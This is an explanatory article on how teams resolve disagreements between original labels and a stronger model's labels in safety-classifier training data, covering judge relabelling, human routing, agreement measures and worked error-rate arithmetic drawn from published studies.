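# Settling disputed labels in safety training data: a stronger model's label or a human decision

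## Disputed labels and two ways to settle them

A safety classifier is a model that judges whether a message is, for example, "safe" or "unsafe". Companies run one alongside a chatbot to check user messages and chatbot replies, and to block or flag any that violate a written policy. Developers collect example messages, label each one, and train the classifier to reproduce the labels, rather than programming in each rule of the policy. The Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 1.19 million such examples to train a family of classifiers (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

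Training adjusts the model in small steps to make the attached label a more probable output. A wrong label affects the model as strongly as a right one. The proportion of safe to unsafe examples also matters. When the Qwen Team doubled the share of safe examples in a balanced training set, the classifier became more permissive and changed its labels for some borderline test messages from unsafe to safe.

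Some labels come from paid annotators. For *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA had 12 people label chatbot conversations, with at least three people per conversation, and took the majority vote. Other labels come from word lists. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) checked publicly available safety datasets by hand and found that many labels were based on keywords, without regard for context. Labels also come from older models. For *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) took harm labels for real chat prompts from OpenAI's moderation service and used GPT-4 to label synthetic conversations. When they had people label 500 of the GPT-4 items, the human vote matched GPT-4 on 92% of items for whether the prompt was harmful, but only 82% for whether the response was harmful. An example's original label is the one it has before any review, whatever its source.

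### One message, two procedures

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to continue a crime story. The draft ends with a debt collector telling a shopkeeper, "Pay by Friday, or your brother doesn't come home." A hurried crowd worker labels the message unsafe because it contains a threat.

The policy may not settle which label is correct. OpenAI's content taxonomy, from *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), classifies "threats or support for violence" as undesired and "neutral depictions of contextualized violence" as acceptable. *BingoGuard* (2025), which grades content by level of risk, also separates threats of violent acts from literary scenes of violence that are not extremely graphic. The debt collector's line is both a threat and a depiction of one. It is a borderline case because competent readers of the same policy could label it differently.

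Now the team asks a judge, a language model stronger than the classifier being trained, to label the message under the same policy. The judge returns "safe", so the story becomes a disputed example. If the judge had returned "unsafe", the story would be an agreed example and would normally go into training with no further check, even if the label were wrong.

Under judge relabelling, the team replaces the original label with the judge's. The story enters the training set as safe, and probably no person reads it. Avinash and colleagues at the company FutureAGI used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. For each example, the model gave its reasoning, an explanation and a proposed label. The researchers audited samples of the proposed changes over several rounds, then applied a relabelling rule to the whole dataset. The judge's label differed from the original on 20.9% of 48,218 text examples.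 Of these, 9,738 went from unsafe to safe and only 341 went the other way. The 9,738 probably include fictional threats that a keyword had flagged. For images, the researchers were more cautious and allowed changes only towards "unsafe".

Under routing, the team sends the story to a person, the adjudicator, who decides the label. The adjudicator reads the scene around the threat, consults the policy, and may agree with either the judge or the crowd worker. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, built a dataset this way from 32,460 conversations. Three models from three different companies relabelled each conversation. Where all three gave the same verdict and named the same kinds of violation, the team accepted the label, which settled 20,133 conversations. The other 12,327, or 38%, went to trained annotators who worked from written definitions and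 standard examples. Only disagreements among the three models counted as disputes, and the original labels did not count. The share is high partly because the models were treated as disagreeing if they named different kinds of violation, even when all three returned "unsafe".

The procedures can be combined. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) at Ant Group compared original labels with those of the model GLM-5.1 and kept the examples where the two matched. When the labels differed, they ran the model three more times. If all three runs supported a new label, an expert checked it, and the team kept the change if the expert confirmed it and dropped the example if not. If the runs disagreed, the team gave the example a third label, "Borderline". The crime story could therefore be labeled safe, labeled borderline, or dropped.

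A third label records the doubt, but someone still has to decide whether the product blocks the message. Ghosh and colleagues gave their annotators the option "Needs Caution", and mention dark humour and dramatic interpretations as grey areas that might be more acceptable in a gaming product than in a business one. In the experiments they report, they treated "Needs Caution" as "safe".

### Error and legitimate disagreement

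When two labels differ, sometimes neither is a mistake. *CourtGuard* (2026) attributes many mismatches between its system and an existing dataset to differences in what the labels mean. The dataset records separately whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused, while the system returns a single verdict. The label for a response that opens with a refusal and then gives harmful help is therefore hard to convert from one scheme to the other.

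A label error is a label that the written policy, properly applied, does not support. Legitimate disagreement occurs when competent people give different labels for valid reasons. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) also uses annotators' reasons to distinguish the two, and it introduces a way to test for the difference. In its task, which was unrelated to safety, annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, each of them judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation. Of 878 distinct labels, 129 (about 15%) were errors by this test. The remaining labels still averaged 1.5 per sentence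 pair. The study selected pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so these proportions do not carry over to ordinary data, but the sample clearly contained both errors and legitimate disagreement.

The share of disagreement that comes from error varies with the task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that annotators disagree on more than 30% of examples in two datasets of preferences between chatbot answers, and that pure error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Error probably accounts for a larger share of disagreement in safety labels, because a content policy leaves less room for taste than preferences do.

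Errors also differ in how they are spread. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research and write an observed label as a sum:

Y = μ + β + ρ + σ

Here μ is the example's true label, β is the error that comes from the example's difficulty, ρ is the annotator's stable tendency, and σ is a one-off mistake. If a tired annotator misses the opening sentence that introduces the crime story as fiction, that error is part of σ and could happen on any message. Another annotator's habit of flagging every threat in every story, whatever the policy allows, is part of ρ.

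Slips of the first sort are random errors. They follow no pattern that a classifier could learn, although Chew and colleagues cite work showing that even random errors can bias a trained model. The second annotator produces systematic errors, which recur on examples that share some feature, so a classifier can learn them. Word lists produce many errors of this kind. Rao and colleagues give the example "How to kill a Python process?", a harmless question about stopping a computer program. A list containing "kill" flags every question of that form, and a classifier trained on the resulting labels may learn to do the same. In the terms of the formula, a judge that labels a whole dataset is a single annotator with one set of stable tendencies.

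### When a label can be correct

A label can be wrong only if there is a right one, and whether there is depends on the annotators' task. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of task. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply one written rule and keep their own opinions out of it. In descriptive labelling, they give their own opinions, and the dataset works like a survey.

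If twenty people are asked whether they personally find the crime story unsafe and seven say yes, the result is seven out of twenty. Replacing those seven answers with a judge's label would falsify the survey. If they are asked instead whether the story violates a given policy, a person can get the answer wrong. According to Röttger and colleagues, disagreement under a prescriptive rule means either that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. A classifier that enforces a company's policy needs prescriptive labels, and only with such labels does "correct label" have a clear meaning, namely the label that the policy requires.

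Röttger and colleagues concede that no guidelines cover every possible message. If the policy doesn't cover threats in fiction, for example, the adjudicator has no correct label to find and has to make a ruling.

There is also an objection to relying on written rules at all. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue that for matters such as toxicity, where users have to be able to agree with the classifier, the labels should represent what those users think. They retell a story about researchers who sorted television programmes by violence and focused so narrowly on agreement among labellers that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Labels can be correct under a policy that most viewers would find absurd, and fixing that requires changing the policy rather than relabelling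 examples one at a time.

### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement, the share of examples to which two sources give the same label, is the simplest measure of how far they agree. It makes agreement look better than it is when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose the original labels and the judge's labels cover the same 100 messages, and each source marks 90 safe and 10 unsafe. They agree on 84 safe messages and 4 unsafe ones, so percentage agreement is 88%. But two sources assigning labels at random in those proportions would both choose "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of messages and both choose "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance.

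Kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Each source marked ten messages unsafe, but only four were the same, which fits the low figure. If both sources had split their labels evenly between safe and unsafe, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76. Cohen's kappa, used here, compares two labellers, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups.

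Röttger and colleagues report both percentage agreement and kappa for an experiment in which 60 annotators, in three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The group asked for personal feelings reached 73.9% agreement but a kappa of only 0.20. The group told to apply "the criteria for hate speech", with only a short definition, did no better, at 72.5% and 0.15. The group with detailed guidelines reached 93.7% and 0.78, which suggests that asking annotators to follow a rule helps little unless the rule is spelled out. Ghosh and colleagues report about 74% agreement for their safety annotators, which could correspond to a poor kappa or a decent one, depending on how often the annotators used each label.

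Kappa measures how much people disagree, but not what they disagree about. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same 33 annotators rate chatbot answers one at a time and also compare them in pairs. Kappa was similar for the two tasks, at 0.48 and 0.43, but the examples that provoked strong disagreement were mostly different, with an overlap of 0.25 where 1 would mean identical sets. Kappa also can't show whether a label that annotators agree on is right. To check that, a team needs a gold set, a collection of examples with carefully decided human labels that it keeps out of training and uses only to measure quality.

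### The case for adopting the judge's label

Judge relabelling is fast and seems to replace a worse label with a better one. The argument for preferring it to routing disputed labels to a human needs three premises.

1. On disputed examples, the judge is right more often than the original label. A judge's accuracy over the whole dataset does not establish this, because agreed examples keep their labels in any case.
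2. The judge's errors do not follow a pattern that the classifier will learn. A judge might fix a thousand labels and still pass every real threat that a user has dressed up as a story. The dataset would then contain fewer errors, and the classifier could acquire a new weakness.
3. People would not do enough better to justify their cost. Without this premise, the judge's advantage over the original label is a reason to stop trusting the original label, and no reason to prefer the judge to an adjudicator. The relevant people are the ones a team could actually hire, working with the policy it actually has.

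## When each way lowers the error rate

Three error rates determine whether a judge or an adjudicator leaves fewer wrong labels in a dataset. Let e be the share of original labels that are wrong, j the share of the judge's labels that are wrong, and h the share of disputed examples on which the adjudicator decides wrongly. "Wrong" means contrary to the written policy, which gives each example one correct label, safe or unsafe.

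### The arithmetic for two labels

Assume that the errors are independent, meaning that the judge is no more likely to fail on an example because the original label is wrong. (Real errors tend to overlap, which hides some of them from any comparison.) With only two labels, a dispute arises when exactly one source is wrong. The original label is wrong and the judge right on a share e(1 − j) of the examples, and the reverse holds on a share j(1 − e). The disputed share is therefore

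D = e(1 − j) + j(1 − e)

When both sources are wrong, they give the same wrong label, and the example counts as agreed. Take 10,000 examples with e = 10% and j = 5%:

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original label right | 8,550 | 450 |
| Original label wrong | 950 | 50 |

The judge is right in 950 of the 1,400 disputes. Using its label in every dispute corrects those 950 errors and introduces 450 new ones. Including the 50 errors that both sources share, the total falls from 1,000 to 500.

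That is exactly the judge's own 5% error rate, because every example now carries the judge's label. Agreed examples already had it, and the team has just given it to the disputed ones. The error rate becomes j, whatever e was and whether or not the errors are independent. The team would have got the same result by deleting the original labels and having the judge label everything. Judge relabelling lowers the error rate only if j is smaller than e.

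Routing leaves the 50 shared errors plus whatever the adjudicator gets wrong among the 1,400 disputes, or 1,400h + 50. An adjudicator with h = 15% leaves 260 errors, about half as many as the judge. One with h = 40% leaves 610, and the team would have done better to trust the judge. The two procedures tie when 1,400h + 50 = 500, at an h of about 32%. In general the break-even point is

h* = j(1 − e) / D

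This is the judge's own error rate on disputed examples. The shared errors drop out, because neither procedure touches them.

The more accurate the judge is, the more accurate a human adjudicator has to be to improve on it. At j = 2%, the judge is wrong on only 180 of 1,160 disputes, so the adjudicator's error rate on disputes has to stay below 16%. Worse original labels also raise the bar. With e = 20% and j = 5%, most disputes come from bad original labels. The judge is wrong on 400 of 2,300, and the break-even error rate falls to 17%. If the judge is only as accurate as the original labels, the adjudicator just has to be right on more than half of the disputes.

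The judge in the example wins 68% of its disputes. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) reports real figures from two datasets for detecting hallucination rather than unsafe content. When two models agreed with each other but not with the dataset label, human adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases in one dataset and 87% in the other. If those adjudicators were right, a different team of people would have needed error rates below 29% and 13% on these disputes to improve on the models. A single judge would probably win fewer disputes, because two models that agree are more reliable than one.

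### Adopting only confident labels

The original labels matter again if the team adopts the judge's label only when the judge is confident. Suppose the judge is confident on 1,000 of the 1,400 disputes and right on 800 of those, but right on only 150 of the other 400. If the team keeps the original label on those 400, it has 200 + 150 + 50 = 400 errors, fewer than the judge's 500. The whole gain comes from the disputes where the judge is unsure, because the original label is right more often there. If the judge had been right on most of those too, keeping the original labels would have added errors.

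The team could also send only the 400 unsure disputes to people. That leaves 250 + 400h errors, where h is now the human error rate on those 400. If h is 25%, 350 errors remain, and the adjudicators read 400 examples instead of 1,400.

All of this depends on the judge's confidence tracking its accuracy. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a cheap judge that returns only a label and its probabilities, and passed its uncertain verdicts to the stronger model GPT-6. They used general tasks, such as picking the better of two answers. With a threshold fixed in advance, the two models together were 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone on 1,610 comparisons, and GPT-6 decided only 31% of them. But GPT-6 was highly confident in a larger share of its errors. On paired answers, it gave a probability of at least 0.9 to between 25% and 41% of its wrong labels, compared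 with 12% to 21% for the cheap judge. A team that accepted every GPT-6 label at 0.9 or above would have let through at least a quarter of that model's errors.

Li and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy on about 100 labelled examples from the task at hand. In their tests, this cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%. For toxic comments in French, *ToxiFrench* (2025) describes a similar process in which a high-confidence rule labelled 90% of the comments and people then labelled the rest. On a check sample of 500, the automatic labels matched human ones almost perfectly.

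### Why h is higher on disputed examples

A team that tests its adjudicators on a random sample will underestimate h, their error rate on disputed examples, because disputes contain a larger share of hard examples. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 examples are hard, and people get 25% of the hard ones and 2% of the easy ones wrong, for an average error rate of 6.6%. If 900 hard examples and 250 easy ones are disputed, the adjudicators will make 225 + 5 = 230 errors on 1,150 examples. Their h is 20%, about three times the rate the team measured.

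Disputes do seem to be more common on hard examples. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 language models with human labellers across 14 studies. It sorts texts by whether two people agreed on the label, then compares each model's label with a third person's. In the seven studies where people agreed least overall, the models matched the third person on about 81% of the texts the first two had agreed on, but only 65% of the texts they had disagreed on.

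Experts run into the same difficulty. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 TikTok comments that crowd workers had marked as anti-immigrant or not. The expert matched the crowd's majority on 96.3% of the comments where the crowd was unanimous and on 71.8% of those where it was split. The 28% mismatch on split comments is close to the 32% break-even point, though it isn't an error rate, since either side could have been wrong. Overall agreement was 88.3%, which is a poor guide to agreement on the examples an adjudicator would actually receive.

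### How many safety labels are wrong

The example's e of 10% is within the range of published estimates, though these don't all measure the same thing. The best-known come from *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which looked for label errors without a judge. Its method turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together, and assumes that a text and its nearest neighbours have the same true label. It uses how often neighbouring labels agree to estimate how often each true label gets recorded as the other one. It then ranks the examples by how badly their labels fit their neighbours' labels and marks the worst as errors. For example, it caught a chatbot's reply that "You cannot legally hack Amazon to get free books", which the dataset had labelled unsafe.

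Zhu and colleagues found errors in 6.16% of labels on average across 11 datasets, with rates from about 2% to about 15%, though people did not fully check the detected errors. The two highest rates are partly due to how the researchers assigned labels. The 15.11% rate comes from a dataset of paired conversations, in which they labelled the less harmful conversation of each pair harmless even though both could be harmful. The 12.36% rate comes from a dataset in which they gave each exchange the label of the long conversation it belonged to. The other nine datasets average about 4.5%, and seven of them are different labels on one collection of online comments.

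The method marked 6.96% of the labels as errors in BeaverTails, a large collection of chatbot exchanges labelled for safety. It also estimated higher error rates, with 15.4% of the truly safe exchanges labelled unsafe and 11.1% of the truly unsafe ones labelled safe. Zhu and colleagues take the errors left after cleaning as a sign that their detection is conservative. The assumption about neighbours could also be failing, because a harmless question and a dangerous one in safety data often differ by only a word.

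A more recent audit of BeaverTails gives a figure near the higher estimate. *CourtGuard* reviewed examples on which its system disagreed with the dataset, and changed a label only if three human auditors all accepted the system's reasoning. It changed 14.67% of the labels in a small sample of BeaverTails and 14.44% in a sample of ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations. The audit didn't check examples on which the system and the dataset agreed, which pushes the figures down. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) notes that its own audit gives a lower bound for the same reason. But the *CourtGuard* auditors saw the system's argument before they decided, which probably pushes the figures up.

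Many of the changes also reflect differences in what the labels mean rather than mistakes by the original annotators. This distinction matters little to a team that trains a classifier on borrowed data, because e in the formulas is the error rate under the team's own policy. A label that is wrong under that policy counts as an error even if it was right under someone else's.

The share of disputed examples, D, is much easier to measure than e, but it doesn't determine e without the judge's error rate, j. Rearranging the formula for D gives e = (D − j) / (1 − 2j). Avinash and colleagues' judge disagreed with their original text labels on 20.9% of examples. If that judge was wrong 5% of the time, e was about 18%, and relabelling with the judge would remove most of the errors. If it was wrong 15% of the time, e was about 8%, and relabelling would nearly double the errors. Distinguishing these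 cases requires a gold set. Disputed shares of this size are common. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of language models conflict on 10% to 20% of BeaverTails examples.

### Missed harm and false alarms

So far every error has counted the same, but few teams consider a missed harm (an unsafe message labelled safe) and a false alarm (a safe message labelled unsafe) equally bad. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 examples are truly unsafe, and that the judge and the original labels each have the same error rate on safe examples as on unsafe ones. The judge's reliability in the 1,400 disputes then depends heavily on which label it gives. When it says "safe" against an original "unsafe", it is right on 760 of 850. When it says "unsafe" against an original "safe", it is right on only 190 of 550. The judge is equally accurate on both kinds of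 message, but there are four times as many safe messages on which it can raise a false alarm.

A team can therefore adopt the judge's changes in one direction only:

| Procedure | Missed harms | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original labels | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Judge relabelling | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Adopt only changes to "safe" | 290 | 40 | 330 |
| Adopt only changes to "unsafe" | 10 | 1,160 | 1,170 |
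| Routing, h = 15% | 52 | 208 | 260 |
| Routing, h = 40% | 122 | 488 | 610 |

Adopting only the changes to "safe" leaves fewer errors than the judge alone, but almost three times as many missed harms. It is the better choice only if a missed harm is less than about twice as bad as a false alarm. Adopting only the changes to "unsafe", as Avinash and colleagues did for images, produces the most errors. It is still better than judge relabelling if a missed harm is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm.

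Real judges may also favour one label. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge differed from the human label on 13.6% of 7,838 texts, close to the example's 14%. It labelled 748 texts as hate that people had labelled as not hate, and did the reverse for 270. A single error rate can also hide a large difference between the error rates for each label. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), people rechecked 5,000 conversations between programmers that a validation step had not flagged, and found 11 wrong labels. Seven were among the 200 conversations labelled toxic (3.5%), and four were among the 4,800 labelled non-toxic (under 0.1%).

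### More than two classes

Many datasets also record the kind of harm, so two sources can both be wrong and still disagree. With K classes and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the share of examples on which both sources agree on a wrong label falls from ej to ej/(K − 1). With three classes, the 50 hidden errors in the example become 25, and the other 25 become disputes in which neither label is right. An adjudicator who may only pick one of the two labels can't fix those 25. Judge relabelling still gives an error rate of j, and the break-even h rises only from 32% to 33%.

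Error rates vary a lot, because finer labels are harder to get right. Five reviewers checked all 1,000 records of AI agents' actions in *ATBench* (2026) after automatic filtering. They changed the safe or unsafe verdict on 5 records, but corrected the source of the risk, the type of failure or the resulting harm on 129. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that a trained classifier disagreed with 597 of 1,922 test labels in a dataset with the classes normal, offensive and hateful. Two researchers reviewed those disputes and found 335 of the labels problematic (17% of the test set), partly because the labellers had been inconsistent in separating offensive from hateful.

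## Adopting the judge's label

Two teams that replace original labels with a stronger model's can end up with very different datasets, depending on what the judge reads, how they measure its confidence, and what they do with an example when the two labels conflict.

### The procedure

In its simplest form, judge relabelling has five steps.

1. The team writes a prompt containing the written policy, the message and the permitted labels.
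2. The judge returns a label, in some setups after writing out its reasoning.
3. The team measures how confident the judge is in that label.
4. The team compares the label with the original one to find the disputed examples.
5. If the judge's confidence in a disputed example is above a chosen threshold, the team flips the original label to the judge's. Otherwise the original label stays.

The confidence usually comes from probabilities that the model already computes to write its answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the prompt permits only the answers "0" and "1", the probability of the chosen answer can serve as the confidence. Suppose the judge labels the crime story safe with a probability of 0.97. A team with a threshold of 0.95 would flip the label, while one with a threshold of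 0.99 would leave the story marked unsafe.

Some providers don't disclose these probabilities, but a team can instead run the judge several times and count how often it gives the same label. Liu and colleagues did roughly this with their three extra runs. Repeated runs reveal little at temperature 0, because the model then always picks the most probable token. Avinash and colleagues used that setting and describe no confidence threshold.

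The team also needs a rule for answers that match none of the permitted labels. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, gave such answers for 124 texts. The researchers labelled these texts by hand and found that 70 were hate speech, a much higher proportion than in the dataset as a whole. Discarding them would have removed mostly hateful texts.

### Variants

A team can drop a disputed example instead of flipping its label. In the earlier illustration with 10,000 examples, dropping all 1,400 disputes leaves 8,600 examples with 50 errors, an error rate of 0.6%, which is far lower than with any of the other procedures. But a large share of the hard examples are disputed, so the classifier would train on fewer of the messages it is most likely to get wrong. The crime story would disappear from the training set, probably along with many other stories that contain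 threats.

Dropping examples can also remove a lot of data. Liu and colleagues started with 1,918,565 examples and kept 58% after cleaning. They could have kept more by restoring the original label whenever an expert rejected the judge's change.

Another option is to allow changes in one direction only. Ghosh and colleagues did this in effect, because their annotators had judged each conversation as a whole. An "unsafe" label might refer to a dangerous question that the chatbot had refused to answer. If the annotators' vote was "safe", Ghosh and colleagues labelled the chatbot's response safe too. If the vote was "unsafe", a jury of three language models decided by majority whether the response itself was harmful. The jury could change a label from unsafe to safe but not the reverse, so a harmful response that the annotators had missed stayed in the data as safe.

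A panel of models can also replace a single judge. For *CHILLGuard* (2026), a Chinese-language safety classifier, researchers had four models vote on each label and sent ties to a fifth, much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. This always produces a label without involving a person. Mo and colleagues instead sent their panel's disagreements to people.

A panel is useful only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Mo and colleagues chose models from three companies so that no single company's approach to safety would dominate. Ghosh and colleagues tested a fourth model, Nemotron-4-340B, for their jury but left it out because its labels were strongly correlated with those of two members.

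The last variant adds a class for unclear cases. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a way to build one without asking a judge directly. The Qwen Team split the training data into two halves. They trained two models on each half, changing the mix of examples so that a strict model leaned towards "unsafe" and a permissive one leaned towards "safe". Each pair then labelled the other half, and messages on which the two conflicted became "controversial".

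A product can treat controversial messages as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The Qwen Team compared classifiers trained with and without the extra class, using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a classifier finds most of the unsafe messages and raises few false alarms. These are the results for prompts in two public test sets:

| Test set | Without the class | Strict mode | Loose mode |
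|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |

The better mode gains 5 to 10 points, and the worse one loses 5 to 11. The extra class therefore helps a team that knows how strict its policy is, but it doesn't settle whether a particular message is a violation.

The size of an unclear class is weak evidence of how many messages are really unclear. In Liu and colleagues' final dataset, 5.5% of examples are "Borderline", but the team had sampled the data to meet a target of about 5%.

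### How often the judge is right in a dispute

The case for judge relabelling rests on the premise that the judge is right more often than the original label on disputed examples. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, using four datasets. Each example pairs a source text with a summary, chatbot reply, claim about a Wikipedia passage, or paraphrase, and the label records whether that second text is factually consistent with the source.

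The researchers drew 160 test examples from each dataset and relabelled them with four language models. For the main results, they combined two of these, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2. Each model answered four differently worded prompts, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. They used the label with the higher average as the judge's label and that average as the confidence.

Two experts then labelled the disputed examples without seeing the original label or the judge's. They worked separately at first, then discussed the cases where they disagreed. In one dispute, the source text describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the chatbot's reply is "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label was "inconsistent". The judge gave "consistent" a probability of 0.98, and the experts also labelled the reply "consistent".

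The judge did worse overall than this example suggests. The published percentages convert to whole numbers of examples, which show how many errors there would have been if the team had adopted the judge's label in every dispute:

| Dataset (160 examples each) | Disputed | Original label wrong | Judge right in disputes | Errors after adopting every judge label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63 (39.4%) | 27 (16.9%) | 43% | 36 |
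| Chatbot replies | 55 (34.4%) | 34 (21.2%) | 62% | 21 |
| Wikipedia claims | 28 (17.5%) | 13 (8.1%) | 46% | 15 |
| Paraphrases | 36 (22.5%) | 10 (6.2%) | 28% | 26 |
| All four | 182 (28.4%) | 84 (13.1%) | 46% | 98 |

The premise holds for the chatbot replies but not for the other three datasets. Adopting every judge label would have raised the total number of errors from 84 to 98. Nahum and colleagues assumed without checking that labels were correct when the two sources agreed, so both totals are probably too low. The difference between the totals would not change, because an error shared by both sources would add one to each.

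When the judge gave its label a probability above 0.95, the experts agreed with it in more than two thirds of disputes, so flipping those labels would have corrected more than two labels for each one it spoiled. The judge was right in only 46% of disputes overall, so it must have been right in fewer than 46% of those where it was less confident, and flipping those labels would have added errors. The pattern held for each of the four models, though it was clearer for Llama 3 than for Mistral.

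The quality of the original labels matters as much as the quality of the judge. For the summaries and the chatbot replies, the original labels were majority votes of three annotators who had trained on two pilot studies. Nahum and colleagues also tested a dataset of 1,600 summaries rated from 1 to 5, treating crowd workers' ratings as the original labels and experts' ratings as correct. They counted a dispute only if the judge and the crowd differed by more than one point. The judge, a combination of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, was closer to the experts more often than the crowd was, at every level of confidence. In a dispute, a judge is probably also right more often than labels inherited from hurried crowd workers or a word list.

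Untrained crowd workers would not have been useful adjudicators either. The researchers recruited some through Amazon Mechanical Turk to label 100 examples from each of the four main datasets. They rejected 49% of the submissions, often because the worker had copied the text instead of explaining the label. Kappa for the accepted labels was 0.07 overall and about zero on the disputed examples.

These percentages may not apply directly to a safety dataset, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and answered with a single token, without reasoning first. Newer judges are probably right in more disputes, as the models were in the two hallucination datasets described earlier, although those figures covered only cases where two models agreed.

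The experts were two of the paper's authors. Before discussion, they agreed on only 75.7% of the examples they reviewed, with a kappa of 0.49. Afterwards, they mostly changed labels from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one of them had noticed a contradiction the other had missed. Their final verdicts are therefore more reliable than either person's first answers, but some could still be wrong.

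None of the data concerned safety. Whether a summary contradicts its source usually depends only on the two texts, while the label for the crime story also depends on how a policy treats fiction. For a safety team, the useful part is the method, in which people review a sample of disputes without seeing either label and the team calculates how often the judge is right at each level of confidence.

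### Training on the new labels

Fewer wrong labels should produce a better classifier, but the gain may be small. Nahum and colleagues tested this with the examples outside their test set. They chose a confidence threshold and either flipped the labels of all disputed examples above it or dropped those examples. They then trained small models on the modified data and scored them against the corrected test labels. As a control, they flipped or dropped the same number of randomly chosen examples.

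Both methods worked better as the threshold rose, and at high thresholds both clearly improved on the unchanged data. The largest gain was about 4% in ROC AUC, which measures how reliably a model scores consistent texts above inconsistent ones. Changing labels at random brought no such gain, so the improvement did not come merely from disturbing some of the labels, which sometimes helps training.

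Flipping worked better than dropping at high confidence. Nahum and colleagues suggest that this is because flipping keeps the training set at its full size. Each dataset had at most 840 examples for training and validation, so every lost example mattered. The advantage might shrink or disappear for a safety team with a million examples. When the researchers changed labels at random, dropping worked better because most of the flipped labels had been correct.

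For safety classifiers, the evidence comes from comparing versions trained before and after a cleaning step. The Qwen Team first labelled their unlabelled data by a vote among several Qwen models, and these safety labels scored above 90 in F1 on a human-labelled validation set. After adding the controversial class, they split the data in half again and used models trained on each half to correct the other half's labels, with the larger Qwen3-32B as the teacher. This last step raised average F1 by 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the mode and on whether the classifier was judging prompts or responses. On individual test sets, the score for ToxicChat prompts rose by 3.3 points in strict mode, but the score for XSTest responses fell by 1.3 in loose mode.

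Ghosh and colleagues report a much larger gain. A classifier trained with the jury's labels scored 75.3 on the responses in one public test set and 78.9 on those in another. With the annotators' labels for the whole conversation, it scored 51.1 and 52.1, which the researchers describe as no better than chance. The annotators had answered a different question from the one the classifier had to learn, rather than made thousands of mistakes, so almost any sensible label for the response itself would have helped. The Qwen Team's starting labels already matched what its classifier had to learn, and cleaning them made much less difference.

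### Judges and existing safety labels

Avinash and colleagues' judge disagreed with about a fifth of the original text labels, and most of its changes were from unsafe to safe. If their published class counts describe the finished dataset, about 30,500 of the 48,218 text examples were originally labelled unsafe. The judge changed 32% of these to safe, but only 2% of the roughly 17,700 safe labels to unsafe.

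We would expect this pattern from a judge that reads context when the original labels came from keywords, but also from a judge that is too lenient. The researchers' audits could have distinguished the two, but the researchers don't report how many of the sampled changes were right. Without that figure, readers can't tell how many of the changes to "safe" corrected errors rather than introducing them.

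On the same assumption, the relabelling also reduced the unsafe share of the text examples from 63% to 44%. The Qwen Team found that a larger share of safe examples tends to make a classifier more permissive even if every label is correct, so part of any change in the classifier's behaviour may come from the new proportions rather than from better labels. The researchers also turned the text examples into about 48,000 audio clips and gave each clip the label of its source text, so any labelling errors would have carried over to the audio.

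The figures for images are harder to interpret. The rule allowed image labels to change only towards "unsafe", but the published counts list 2,104 images going from unsafe to safe and 1,353 going the other way. The counts may describe what the judge proposed before the researchers applied their rule, in which case the rule blocked about 61% of the judge's proposed changes to image labels. If the counts describe the final labels, the researchers did not follow the rule.

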